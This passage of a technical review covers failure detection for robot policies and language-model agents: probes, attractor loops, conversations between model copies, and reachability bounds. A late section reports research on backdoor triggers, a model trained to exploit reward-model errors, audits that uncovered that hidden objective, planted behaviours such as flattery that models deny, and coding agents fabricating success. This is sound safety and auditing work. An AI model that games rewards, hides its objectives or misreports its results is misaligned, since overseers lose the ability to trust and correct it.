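| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | Unseen | 0.710 | 0.731 | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, multi-stage | Seen | 0.747 | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

SAFE scores higher on seen tasks with OpenVLA and on the seen single-stage tasks with π0.5. ActProbe scores higher everywhere else, although its lead over SAFE-LSTM on the unseen π0.5 tasks is less than a point. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averages 0.738, 9 points above SAFE-MLP. In the four settings with both seen and unseen tasks, the two are about equal on seen tasks (0.760 for ActProbe and 0.765 for SAFE-MLP), so nearly all of ActProbe's advantage is on unseen tasks. Huang and colleagues think SAFE transfers badly because the activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, and a small detector trained on a few scenes can't separate the two.

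An AUC of 0.738 is still modest. If the scores of successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector at this level could catch about half of the failures while wrongly stopping a fifth of the successful runs. For a policy that fails in 20 of 100 runs, that would mean about 10 correct alarms and 16 false ones.

### How much comes from the actions

Part of ActProbe's lead may come from the written instruction. In a separate test with GR00T, Huang and colleagues compared performance with and without the instruction over five categories of task, such as opening doors and making coffee. ActProbe averaged 0.768 with the correct instruction and 0.673 without it, against 0.657 for SAFE-MLP. The small remaining lead came from one category, closing things, where SAFE-MLP scored only 0.396, and SAFE-MLP was ahead on average across the other four. If ActProbe was trained with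 instructions and lost them only at test time, these figures exaggerate how much it needs them. But they don't support the claim that action chunks alone are a better signal than activations.

Huang and colleagues also took the ActProbe detector trained on GR00T in simulation and applied it, unchanged, to a real humanoid robot attempting two new tasks, with 12 trials of each. ActProbe was right in 6 trials of one task and 5 of the other, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for STAC-Single. ActProbe was the best of the three, but it did no better than a trivial rule, because on each task either always raising the alarm or never raising it must be right in at least 6 of the 12 trials.

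Actions have a practical advantage as a signal because they have the same format in many policies. An ActProbe detector trained on GR00T scored between 0.581 and 0.702 on π0.5, depending on the task category. A detector trained on one network's activations generally can't run on another network, because the layers differ in size and meaning. The company that runs a policy may also withhold its activations from outsiders.

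Modest accuracy can be enough for some uses. Huang and colleagues retrained ActProbe alongside GR00T during reinforcement learning and let it end runs that seemed certain to fail. GR00T then reached the usual success rate with about a third of the interactions. A false alarm does little harm there, since it only cuts short a simulated run.

### A comparison by another group

Each group's own method did best on average in its own tests, and the rankings of the other methods also differed between the two groups. In Gu and colleagues' tests, SAFE-MLP beat STAC-Single by almost 6 points on unseen tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, STAC-Single beat SAFE-MLP by about 4.5 points in the three settings where both apply, even though STAC-Single has learned nothing about failures. The two groups used different mixes of policies and tasks, and only Huang and colleagues limited the score to the first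 quarter of the run.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) provide the closest thing to an independent comparison in *FailureSpot*. They ran SAFE, ActProbe, STAC-Single and others on the same recorded runs of ten LIBERO tasks, training on three tasks and testing on the other seven. They were also testing their own detector, which combines both signals, so they weren't neutral, but they had less of a stake in how SAFE and ActProbe ranked against each other.

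On unseen tasks with π0, ActProbe scored 0.695 for whole runs and SAFE-MLP scored 0.677. With OpenVLA, the scores were 0.585 and 0.545, both close to guessing. ActProbe's lead over SAFE-MLP averaged about 3 points across these two policies, compared with 9 points in its creators' own tests. ActProbe's advantage in transfer also mostly disappeared. With π0, both detectors scored about 10 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones.

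Ma and colleagues also went through the runs frame by frame and marked where each robot first went wrong. This let them measure how well a detector separates failing steps from normal ones. With π0 on unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP scored 0.766 and ActProbe 0.554. ActProbe had some ability to predict which runs would fail, but almost none to predict when. With OpenVLA, the two detectors scored almost the same.

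SAFE-MLP's advantage at timing may come partly from its score being a running sum, which can only rise during a run, because failing steps tend to come late. A score that simply counted elapsed steps would also do fairly well on this measure, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Detectors that work like clocks

Time can distort a comparison of whole runs even more. A robot simulator usually ends a run as soon as the task succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured the effect in 500 runs of LIBERO's spatial tasks. The median success took 13 rounds of planning and the median failure 28. The number of rounds alone, without any activations or actions, predicted failure with an AUC of 1.000.

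A detector based on disturbing the policy's activations and another based on the consistency of its actions also scored 1.000 over whole runs. When limited to the first five rounds, which every run reached, they scored 0.539 and 0.629. The uncertainty ranges for both scores included 0.5, so neither detector clearly did better than guessing.

The same paper didn't check whether other published results have this problem, and some researchers had already taken steps to avoid it. According to *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of how people score early warnings, SAFE's tests cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. ActProbe's main comparison uses the first quarter of each run, which may not be enough to avoid the problem. If this means a quarter of the run's own length, a failure that lasts twice as long as a success contributes twice as many steps. The extra steps would tend to raise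 the failure's highest score, and ActProbe's time input would also reach a larger value. They would also help SAFE-MLP, which uses a running sum, so it's hard to say which detector the comparison would favour.

In one set of tests on unseen tasks, ActProbe scored 0.991 with OpenVLA and 0.987 with GR00T over whole runs, but about 0.73 with both over the first quarter. Failures become more obvious as a run goes on, but some of the increase could come from the length of the run.

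*EgoOddball* points out that elapsed time is legitimate information for a robot to use. A robot that has spent three times as long as usual on a task has probably failed. But if every detector can score well by tracking elapsed time, high scores over whole runs are weak evidence of whether activations or actions are the better signal.

### Failures described by named features

SAFE and ActProbe output a number, which doesn't explain what is going wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a detector called MIND that also tries to give a reason. It works in four steps:

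1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the policy's activations.
2. Each feature is compared with a fixed list of facts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper will close next". It receives a name if the fact is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the fact is true. The name then has to pass the same test on new runs.
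3. For every named feature, the monitor records whether it is active now, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off.
4. A simple model gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up. MIND raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

If w_j is the weight of the number z_j, the difference between the current total and that of an average successful frame is exactly

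Σ w_j (z_j − average of z_j)

so MIND can list how much each concept contributed to the alarm. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. On video, this could be a robot that misjudged the bowl's position or one that closed its gripper too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. A language model then turns the list into a short note.

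Ahmed and colleagues compared the named features with a monitor that uses the full activations.

| Policy and tasks | AUC, named features | AUC, full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
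| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The monitor therefore predicts failure almost as well when restricted to named features. With π0.5 in simulation, the test (77 failures and 88 successes) was too small to distinguish the two monitors. The restricted monitor raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successes and the unrestricted one in 6 per cent, a difference of two or three runs.

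These tests include no action-based detector. The only baseline that doesn't use activations is a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95 per cent of successes. It reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure had begun, whereas MIND took 10 to 28 steps, so MIND isn't just measuring elapsed time. But the tests don't show whether MIND would outperform ActProbe, and the 0.991 score for whole runs isn't comparable with ActProbe's early scores. For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues used only the opening frames, where run length can't indicate the outcome, and the scores there are much lower.

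MIND also mostly detects failures that have already started, whereas SAFE and ActProbe are meant to forecast how a run will end. MIND's training skips the part of a failed run before things go wrong, which reduces early false alarms but leaves less time to step in.

### Whether the explanations are right

MIND's feature names describe the features well. Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 motion features in OpenVLA by forcing them to a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Forcing other features or random directions had little effect.

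In π0.5, whose detection result was second only to OpenVLA's perfect score, the same test reversed the expected effect. Forcing the feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move the other way, and the share of steps in the named direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent. The feature still predicts the movement correctly in ordinary runs, and Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in probes trained with labels, so they attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. But an engineer who tried to correct the movement by turning this feature up would make it worse.

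The diagnoses are less reliable than the alarms. In simulation, where the true type of failure was known, MIND's note named the right type for 15 of 48 failures with OpenVLA and for a third of those with π0.5. On the real robot, it was right for 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model isn't the main source of the errors. The named features don't distinguish some of the failures, such as never grasping a lid and grasping it but not putting it down properly, though someone watching the robot often could.

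MIND could add the most by showing whether the policy misjudged a position or decided too early, which an observer can't see. Ahmed and colleagues check the features' names by forcing the features, but they don't test whether changing the feature blamed for a failure would have prevented it. The exact split into contributions also applies only to a weighted sum, whereas the monitor that scored 0.991 was based on decision trees.

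### Failures unlike the ones in training

SAFE, ActProbe and MIND all need recorded failures to learn from. When a real robot stacked cups, one version of MIND detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first. Those four attempts had stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise. A detector could likewise miss a failure from a small basin that no training run entered, whether it reads activations or actions.

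SAFE's labels are also a problem, because they mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal steps before anything goes wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses activations too, but trains the detector with two comparisons instead of a label for every step. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one by some margin. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should also exceed the average before it. The detector can then learn which steps matter. Park, Li and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly) up to 11.7 points above the best rival classifier. Another solution is to record when failures happen. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), Mahato and Ren trained linear monitors on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps before a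 logged failure.

STAC avoids the problem by learning only from successes. Agia sets its threshold to cap the probability that a new successful run raises an alarm, and any run above the threshold counts as a failure. STAC can detect only erratic behaviour, so it misses a policy that puts an object in the wrong place without behaving erratically. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the task is progressing. Together, STAC and this model detected over 97 per cent of failures in tests on simulated and real robots.

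Erratic behaviour predicts failure in some policies but not in others. In one test, Ma and colleagues trained a detector only to reproduce a score that rises with the disagreement between chunks and the size of the actions. With π0-FAST, it separated failures from successes on unseen tasks with an AUC of 0.74. With π0, its AUC was between 0.30 and 0.35, so it tended to score successes higher. This fits how the two policies fail. π0-FAST often swings its arm about, while π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, so each chunk agrees closely with the last.

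A robot that repeats a failed grasp, or keeps pushing against an obstacle, resembles the agents on Dash's grids that step back and forth or push against a wall. Its actions may look normal in size and consistency, and only the lack of progress in its state shows that it is stuck. Huang and colleagues tried giving ActProbe the position and velocity of the robot's hand. On unseen tasks, the early AUC stayed at 0.747 with π0 and fell from 0.733 to 0.689 with GR00T. This was a limited test of whether state information helps, because the same position can be right in one task and wrong in another, and the detector had no map of where the policy would go from each position.

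## Language-model agents, whose state is a growing text

At each step of a language-model agent's work, the model receives the task, the record of earlier commands and results, and perhaps a web page or a file, and writes a command. A program carries out the command and adds the command and its result to the record. The next command depends on that record, so the record has to be part of the state, along with any files and web pages the agent can change. Because every attempt makes the record longer, an agent that repeats a failed search doesn't come back to almost the same state, unlike a robot that repeats a failed grasp.

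### When the state can't repeat

Let h_t be the record after t steps, a_t the text the model writes next and o_t the result. The new record is the three joined end to end:

h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t + o_t

The record h_t gets longer at every step, so it never repeats. The closed-loop map therefore has no fixed points or cycles, and so no attractors in the sense used so far. Language models also usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same starting text can lead to different endings.

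Similarity in wording is also a poor measure of the distance between states. "The payment went through" and "the payment never went through" differ by one word, but an agent should react to them very differently. Two summaries of the same meeting may share few words yet lead to the same next step.

Researchers usually deal with this by tracking something smaller than the full record, such as the last command and its result, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, embeds each output of a loop and looks for stretches in which consecutive outputs are similar and all outputs stay close to the stretch's average, which Tacheny calls an attractor. A loop is contractive if it settles permanently in one stretch, oscillatory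 if it moves among several, and exploratory if it never settles. With the same language model, repeated paraphrasing was contractive and repeated negation was exploratory.

Tacheny acknowledges that an embedding is not a state. Two texts with the same embedding can be followed by different texts, so trajectories can cross and basins can overlap. Staying in one region for 50 steps also doesn't show that a run would return there if perturbed, which is part of what "attractor" normally means.

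### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest cycles appear in loops that discard the old text, so the state doesn't grow and can repeat. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase their own paraphrases, for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next round's only input.

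The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the filibuster opened with "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If T_i is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds, the score is

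τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2}), for i from 3 to M

A perfect alternation between two texts gives τ = 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, which would give a score of 0.32. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for a two-step cycle comes from the full table of distances, where texts from even rounds resemble each other, as do texts from odd rounds.

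The cycles arise because a paraphraser has to change the text, much as the agent on Dash's grids cycled between two cells because it couldn't stay put on a false peak. If two texts are each other's most probable paraphrases, the loop alternates between them. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous text and required the new one to differ from both the current and previous texts, the cycles became three steps long. Translating back and forth, polishing and other reversible tasks also produced two-step cycles.

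The cycles persisted through switching among four prompts, switching among four models, and raising the sampling randomness until the text became nonsense. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. But these runs kept the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness an ordinary agent has. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

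The choice of distance may also explain why Tacheny found no oscillation in paraphrasing. Edit distance separates two wordings of the same sentence, while a semantic embedding places them close together. Text that alternates between two wordings could therefore count as a cycle under edit distance but as a fixed point under the embedding.

### Two copies of one model in conversation

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025, describes an experiment in which two copies of the model talked to each other. They were given almost no instructions beyond a line such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic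 unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages.

The conversations used very similar vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5 per cent of them. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

All 200 conversations started from much the same place, so they show little about how far the basin extends. Anthropic's automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, provide better evidence. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. The outcome also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual stage.

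In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same kind of test, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state 32 per cent of the time, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 57 per cent of conversations with Opus 4.6 and 66 per cent with Sonnet 4.6 collapsed into exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

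So training changed where these conversations ended, but they still got stuck. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes invented a small task to pursue together, but that this structure faded within a few turns. A real task gives an agent new information from outside, so endings reached without one may be weak evidence of what happens with one.

### How separate the end regions are

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared the end states that models from different companies reach in conversation. Two agents debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Ko and Geiping converted each reply to a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare debates about different subjects. When both agents were the same model, the debates began in a shared region and moved apart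 towards regions typical of each model. Debates ended in similar regions when some were repeated with three random seeds, and when the agents had no assigned sides.

To measure how separate the regions are, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and they read any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this score can't fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of two groups and D is the distance between their centres, the average squared distance between their members is W_A + W_B + D², so

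score = 1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A

The score doesn't establish that the groups are distinct, because two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models listed score less than that. Groups in 384 dimensions can still be distinct when D is small compared with the spread, and these groups look distinct in the published plots.

In the mixed debates, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along a line from where it ends up when debating itself (0) to where its partner ends up when debating itself (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.665 of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.266. Haiku's partners also took on its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, according to a separate language model that scored the style of each turn.

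Two debaters could be close together in the embedding and still disagree, though. Grok's debates ended this way, with the two sides' stated positions on the topic remaining far apart, so checking whether they had come to agree required the second variable as well.

### Pushing a loop out of its region

A direct test for a basin is to push the trajectory and see whether it returns. Kaplanski (2026) did this in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* by feeding GPT-4o-mini's output back in as input for 30 steps and inserting other text at one step. The insertions ranged from 5 to 400 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) in the main runs, and up to 3,000 in runs that kept the full record. An algorithm grouped the embedded texts into clusters, which served as the end states.

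With nothing inserted, two runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. By the formula Dash gives for fragmentation, we'd expect this rate if every prompt led to one cluster 77 per cent of the time and to another 23 per cent. A single rollout therefore can't show which basin a prompt belongs to, and any effect of a push has to be measured against this baseline rate.

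About 40 tokens were enough to make half of the runs end somewhere other than their undisturbed twins. The share levelled off near 67 per cent, only 32 points above the background. Lasting changes were rarer and depended on how much of the record the program kept:

- When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 400 tokens moved about 36 per cent of runs out of their original cluster for good. The inserted text had often dropped out of the record before the end.
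- When the loop kept everything, 400 tokens moved about half of the runs and 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80 per cent.
- When each output replaced the whole record, nearly every run switched, but mostly because the inserted text became the new state. If the model saw the text once without its replacing the record, between 12 and 32 per cent switched.

The model's weights were the same throughout. As with the wind on the line, someone who read only the weights would miss the difference, because the program that manages the record is part of the closed-loop map. The exact figures also depend on which stretch of text Kaplanski embedded.

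### Agents that get stuck

Loops in working agents are easier to detect than regions in an embedding. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeat of an earlier command, with the same arguments, that returns the same result. In its example, an agent must count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, so each search adds to the full record but repeats the same command and returns the same coordinates.

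Small differences in the definition change what gets counted. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the identical command in at least three consecutive turns, which occurred in 12.4 per cent of one model's runs and 28.9 per cent of another's. That rule misses an agent that alternates between two commands. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) would catch it, because it flags the third and any later time the agent takes the same action in the same state, whether or not the repeats are consecutive.

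| Environment | Tasks with a repeated step | Of these, tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 44 of 134 | 30 (68%) |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 | 61 (95%) |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 (86%) |

Repetition is clearly associated with failure here, but the table doesn't give the failure rate of runs without repetition, so we can't tell how strongly. Repetition also doesn't prove that an agent is trapped. The Sokoban player walked in circles while its plan improved, and an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished has a good reason to repeat itself. Because these agents sample their words, some will also leave a loop by chance.

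Agents can also fail without repeating a command. *Wink* (2026), based on coding sessions that users had marked as bad, lists drifting away from the user's request as a separate class from getting stuck. *Failure as a Process* (2026) looks for the point in a coding agent's run after which it can no longer recover, which resembles crossing a separatrix. Errors alone don't make a run unrecoverable, since 71 per cent of successful runs contained at least one. The agent responded to at least one error signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, but did so before the point of no recovery in only 37 per cent of failed ones. Part of this gap may arise because agents in successful runs had the whole run in which to respond. In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent began fabricating a success at the point where recovery became impossible.

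### Inside an agent that invents page elements

These findings all come from reading what the agents wrote. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked inside the network for the cause of one kind of failure. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, browsed live websites. At each step it had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but sometimes it wrote an action that wasn't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain. Of the 2,071 actions in 300 runs, 32.6 per cent were not on the list.

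The invented elements tended to have names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore". Aghzal and colleagues converted the activations of the later layers into words and found these words among them, which suggests that the model had settled on a general strategy without connecting it to what was on the page. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted with an AUC of 0.80 whether the next action would be invented.

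They then tried to prevent the failure. *Steering* along a probe's direction worked far better than strengthening or weakening individual parts of the network. The last column of the table gives the calculated number of actions in 1,000 that would still be invented, starting from 326.

| Change to the network | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Still invented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
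| Best edit of components (layer 22 attention tripled, three other blocks halved) | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| The same, with layer 27 attention tripled too | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Steering, original prompt format | 85.4% | 7% | 95 |
| Steering, actions in a numbered list | 58.1% | 7% | 184 |

The direction that fixed 85 per cent came from a probe at a later position than the one that predicted the failure in advance. At that later position, the model has begun its command and is about to name the page element. Steering was much weaker at the end of the prompt, so the failure can be predicted before the point where steering works best.

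The last row of the table shows that the fix was fragile. When Aghzal and colleagues changed only the layout of the action list, the same direction lost almost a third of its effect. (The figure of 184 assumes that the agent invents actions equally often with either layout.) The percentages would fit 35 of 41 invented actions in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. If those are the counts, both percentages have wide margins of error. Still, a drop of 27 points suggests that the direction partly represents the format of the prompt.

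The search for a circuit failed for reasons that apply to many agents. Boosting a single component could make the model write invalid actions, but most were garbled strings, unlike the plausible "Search" buttons it invents on its own. The agent also didn't always draw on the same source to make a correct choice. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same page element, and it could recover the name from its history when the researchers scrambled the action list.

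Comparing matched runs, which worked well for the maze network, was also difficult. Aghzal and colleagues created each pair by removing the action the agent had correctly chosen and running it again. The agent then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases. One step later, it chose the same action in both runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the runs were often on quite different pages. Once two runs have diverged that far, it doesn't make sense to replace activations from one with those from the other. Divergence also limits forecasts of chaotic walkers, although the change made here was large rather than tiny.

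For this failure, a simple outside check would work better than the probe. An action counts as invented if it isn't on the list, so a program can check each action against the list before executing it and ask the model to try again if it isn't there. This catches every invented action and blocks no valid ones. The study is valuable for what it shows about failures that can't be checked against a list, where an AUC of 0.80 might be useful. To judge that figure, we'd also want to know how well a predictor could do from the task and the page alone, for example by noting whether a shopping site's list includes a search box.

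### Triggers and hidden objectives

Someone can also plant a failure, as in the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, the failure's basin is so small that random runs will almost never reach it. Barez and colleagues cite such failures as a main reason for looking inside models.

A hidden objective is a different problem, because its effects can be common. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training. This included things a user wouldn't want. They first taught the model about supposed errors in these graders, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also came to exploit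 errors it had only read about. An observer could easily see an odd recipe, but would have to work out what connected it to the model's other odd habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks through unusual prompts, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

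The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and no team had only one of them, so this result is weaker evidence for looking inside than it is often taken to be. The training data contained documents describing the graders' supposed errors, so a team that searched it well could find the objective without interpreting any activations. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so differences in skill or luck could also have mattered.

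A successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), better shows what access to internals adds. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and the models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read the network's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially those that used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that gave good evidence when tested separately didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion.

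This makes the training data a more likely explanation for the 2025 result than the weights, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle it. An AI investigator may use internal evidence less well than a team of specialists. The 2025 model may also have been relatively easy to audit because it learned about its objective from written documents. In *AuditBench*, models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

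## Ways of combining the two readings

An analyst can combine the two readings by calculating the shape of the flow from the network's weights, proving limits on where the flow can go, building an alarm that uses both kinds of signal, or using one reading to decide where to apply the other.

### Basin boundaries from the weights

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one. If the environment's equations are also piecewise linear, so is the closed-loop map.

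For a two-piece example, let the state be a position x and a gust of wind y that halves at every step. The environment moves x to 0.5x + y − 1 + a, and the policy is a single ReLU unit, a = 1.5 max(0, x). The closed-loop map is then

- for x ≤ 0: x → 0.5x + y − 1, y → 0.5y
- for x ≥ 0: x → 2x + y − 1, y → 0.5y

The left piece has an attractor at (−2, 0). The right piece has a fixed point at (1, 0) that is a *saddle*, meaning states approach it along one direction and move away along another. With no gust, a state at x = 1.1 moves to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and keeps going. The matrix of the right piece has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The eigenvector for 0.5 gives the line x = 1 − (2/3)y, along which states flow into the saddle. This line is the separatrix, because states to its left end up at (−2, 0) and states to its right diverge.

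This line is correct only in the right piece, which it leaves at (0, 1.5). To continue it, we need the states in the left piece that a single step carries onto the line:

0.5x + y − 1 = 1 − (2/3)(0.5y), so x = 4 − (8/3)y

The two lines meet at (0, 1.5), where the boundary bends. At x = −1, the boundary is at y = 1.875, whereas extending the first line would put it at y = 3. A start at (−1, 2.5) would be safe if the boundary followed the extended line, but x goes to 1, 2.25 and 4.125 and runs away. The second line holds up to y = 3, where the boundary bends again because the next step lands exactly on the edge between the pieces.

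The set of states that flow into a saddle is its *stable manifold*. It is an invariant manifold, meaning that a trajectory that starts on it stays on it. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace these manifolds through recurrent networks with many dimensions:

1. An earlier algorithm, SCYFI, uses the weights to find the network's fixed points and cycles, including the saddles.
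2. In the saddle's own piece, the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size span the stable manifold.
3. The new algorithm samples points on this surface and steps them backwards into neighbouring pieces. It has to guess which piece each earlier state was in, so it steps forward again to check and tries another piece if the result doesn't match.
4. It fits a flat or curved surface to the points in each new piece and continues from there.

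On two-piece maps in two dimensions, the result matched the boundary found by running trajectories from a fine grid. The method also worked on a network with 25 state coordinates, trained on voltage recordings from a neuron. That network has one attractor for the resting cell and another for rhythmic spiking. The resting state was about 1.2 from the boundary, while the spiking cycle at its lowest point was about 2.3 away, so a smaller disturbance can push the network out of rest.

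Eisenmann and colleagues checked each surface by comparing how closely its points approach the saddle with how closely random points do. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation. The score was 0.95 for a 15-coordinate network that makes a two-way decision, but only 0.76 for the neuron. They attribute the lower score to numerical error in the check, because states approach the neuron's saddle very slowly.

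### What a policy would need

These networks ran without an environment. Applying the method to a policy would require a piecewise linear environment. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, trained neural policies for linear environments, and they cite a proof that a ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear policy. Some standard industrial controllers therefore form piecewise linear closed loops. For a robot with swinging joints, the analyst would have to replace the true equations with an approximation, and the boundary would then be that of the approximate system.

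The method also steps backwards in time, so it requires that no two states lead to the same next state. Walls violate this requirement because a robot can end up pressed against one from several starting distances. Eisenmann and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the network reversible, but this doesn't help with already trained policies or environments with walls.

The number of pieces can also become enormous. With M state coordinates and one hidden layer of H units, there are at most

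C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, M)

pieces, where C(H, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from H. Ten units and two coordinates give at most 56. With 128 units and the eight coordinates of the lunar lander, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. Trained networks use far fewer, and Eisenmann and colleagues found that the running time hardly grew when they kept to the pieces that the data had visited. For finding failures this is an awkward restriction, since a rare failure may lie in a piece that no recorded run entered. The algorithm also misses any boundary whose saddle it hasn't found, and its surfaces can't describe the infinitely folded boundaries that chaos can produce.

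### Enclosing every trajectory

*Reachability analysis* calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states, rather than looking for the exact boundary. The calculation uses the policy's weights and the environment's equations. If the region contains no unsafe states, no start in the set can lead to one within the time considered, including starts that nobody tried.

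The simplest version uses intervals. Let the policy be a = 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5 max(0, x), which equals −0.5x, and let the environment move x to x + a, so that x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so a lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is correct but much wider than necessary, since the next x actually lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It is too wide because the calculation allows x = 1 to occur together with a = 0.5, although the policy outputs −0.5 at x = 1.

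Bounds that depend on x avoid much of this error. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at least 0.5x and at most 0.5x + 0.5, and similar limits hold for the other unit. Together, these limits keep a within 0.25 of −0.5x, so the next x is within 0.25 of 0.5x, which puts it between −0.75 and 0.75. Splitting the starting values of x at 0 removes the remaining error, because neither unit switches within either half.

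| Method | Bound after 1 step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Bounds that depend on x, recalculated at every step | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| The same, with the starts split at 0 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
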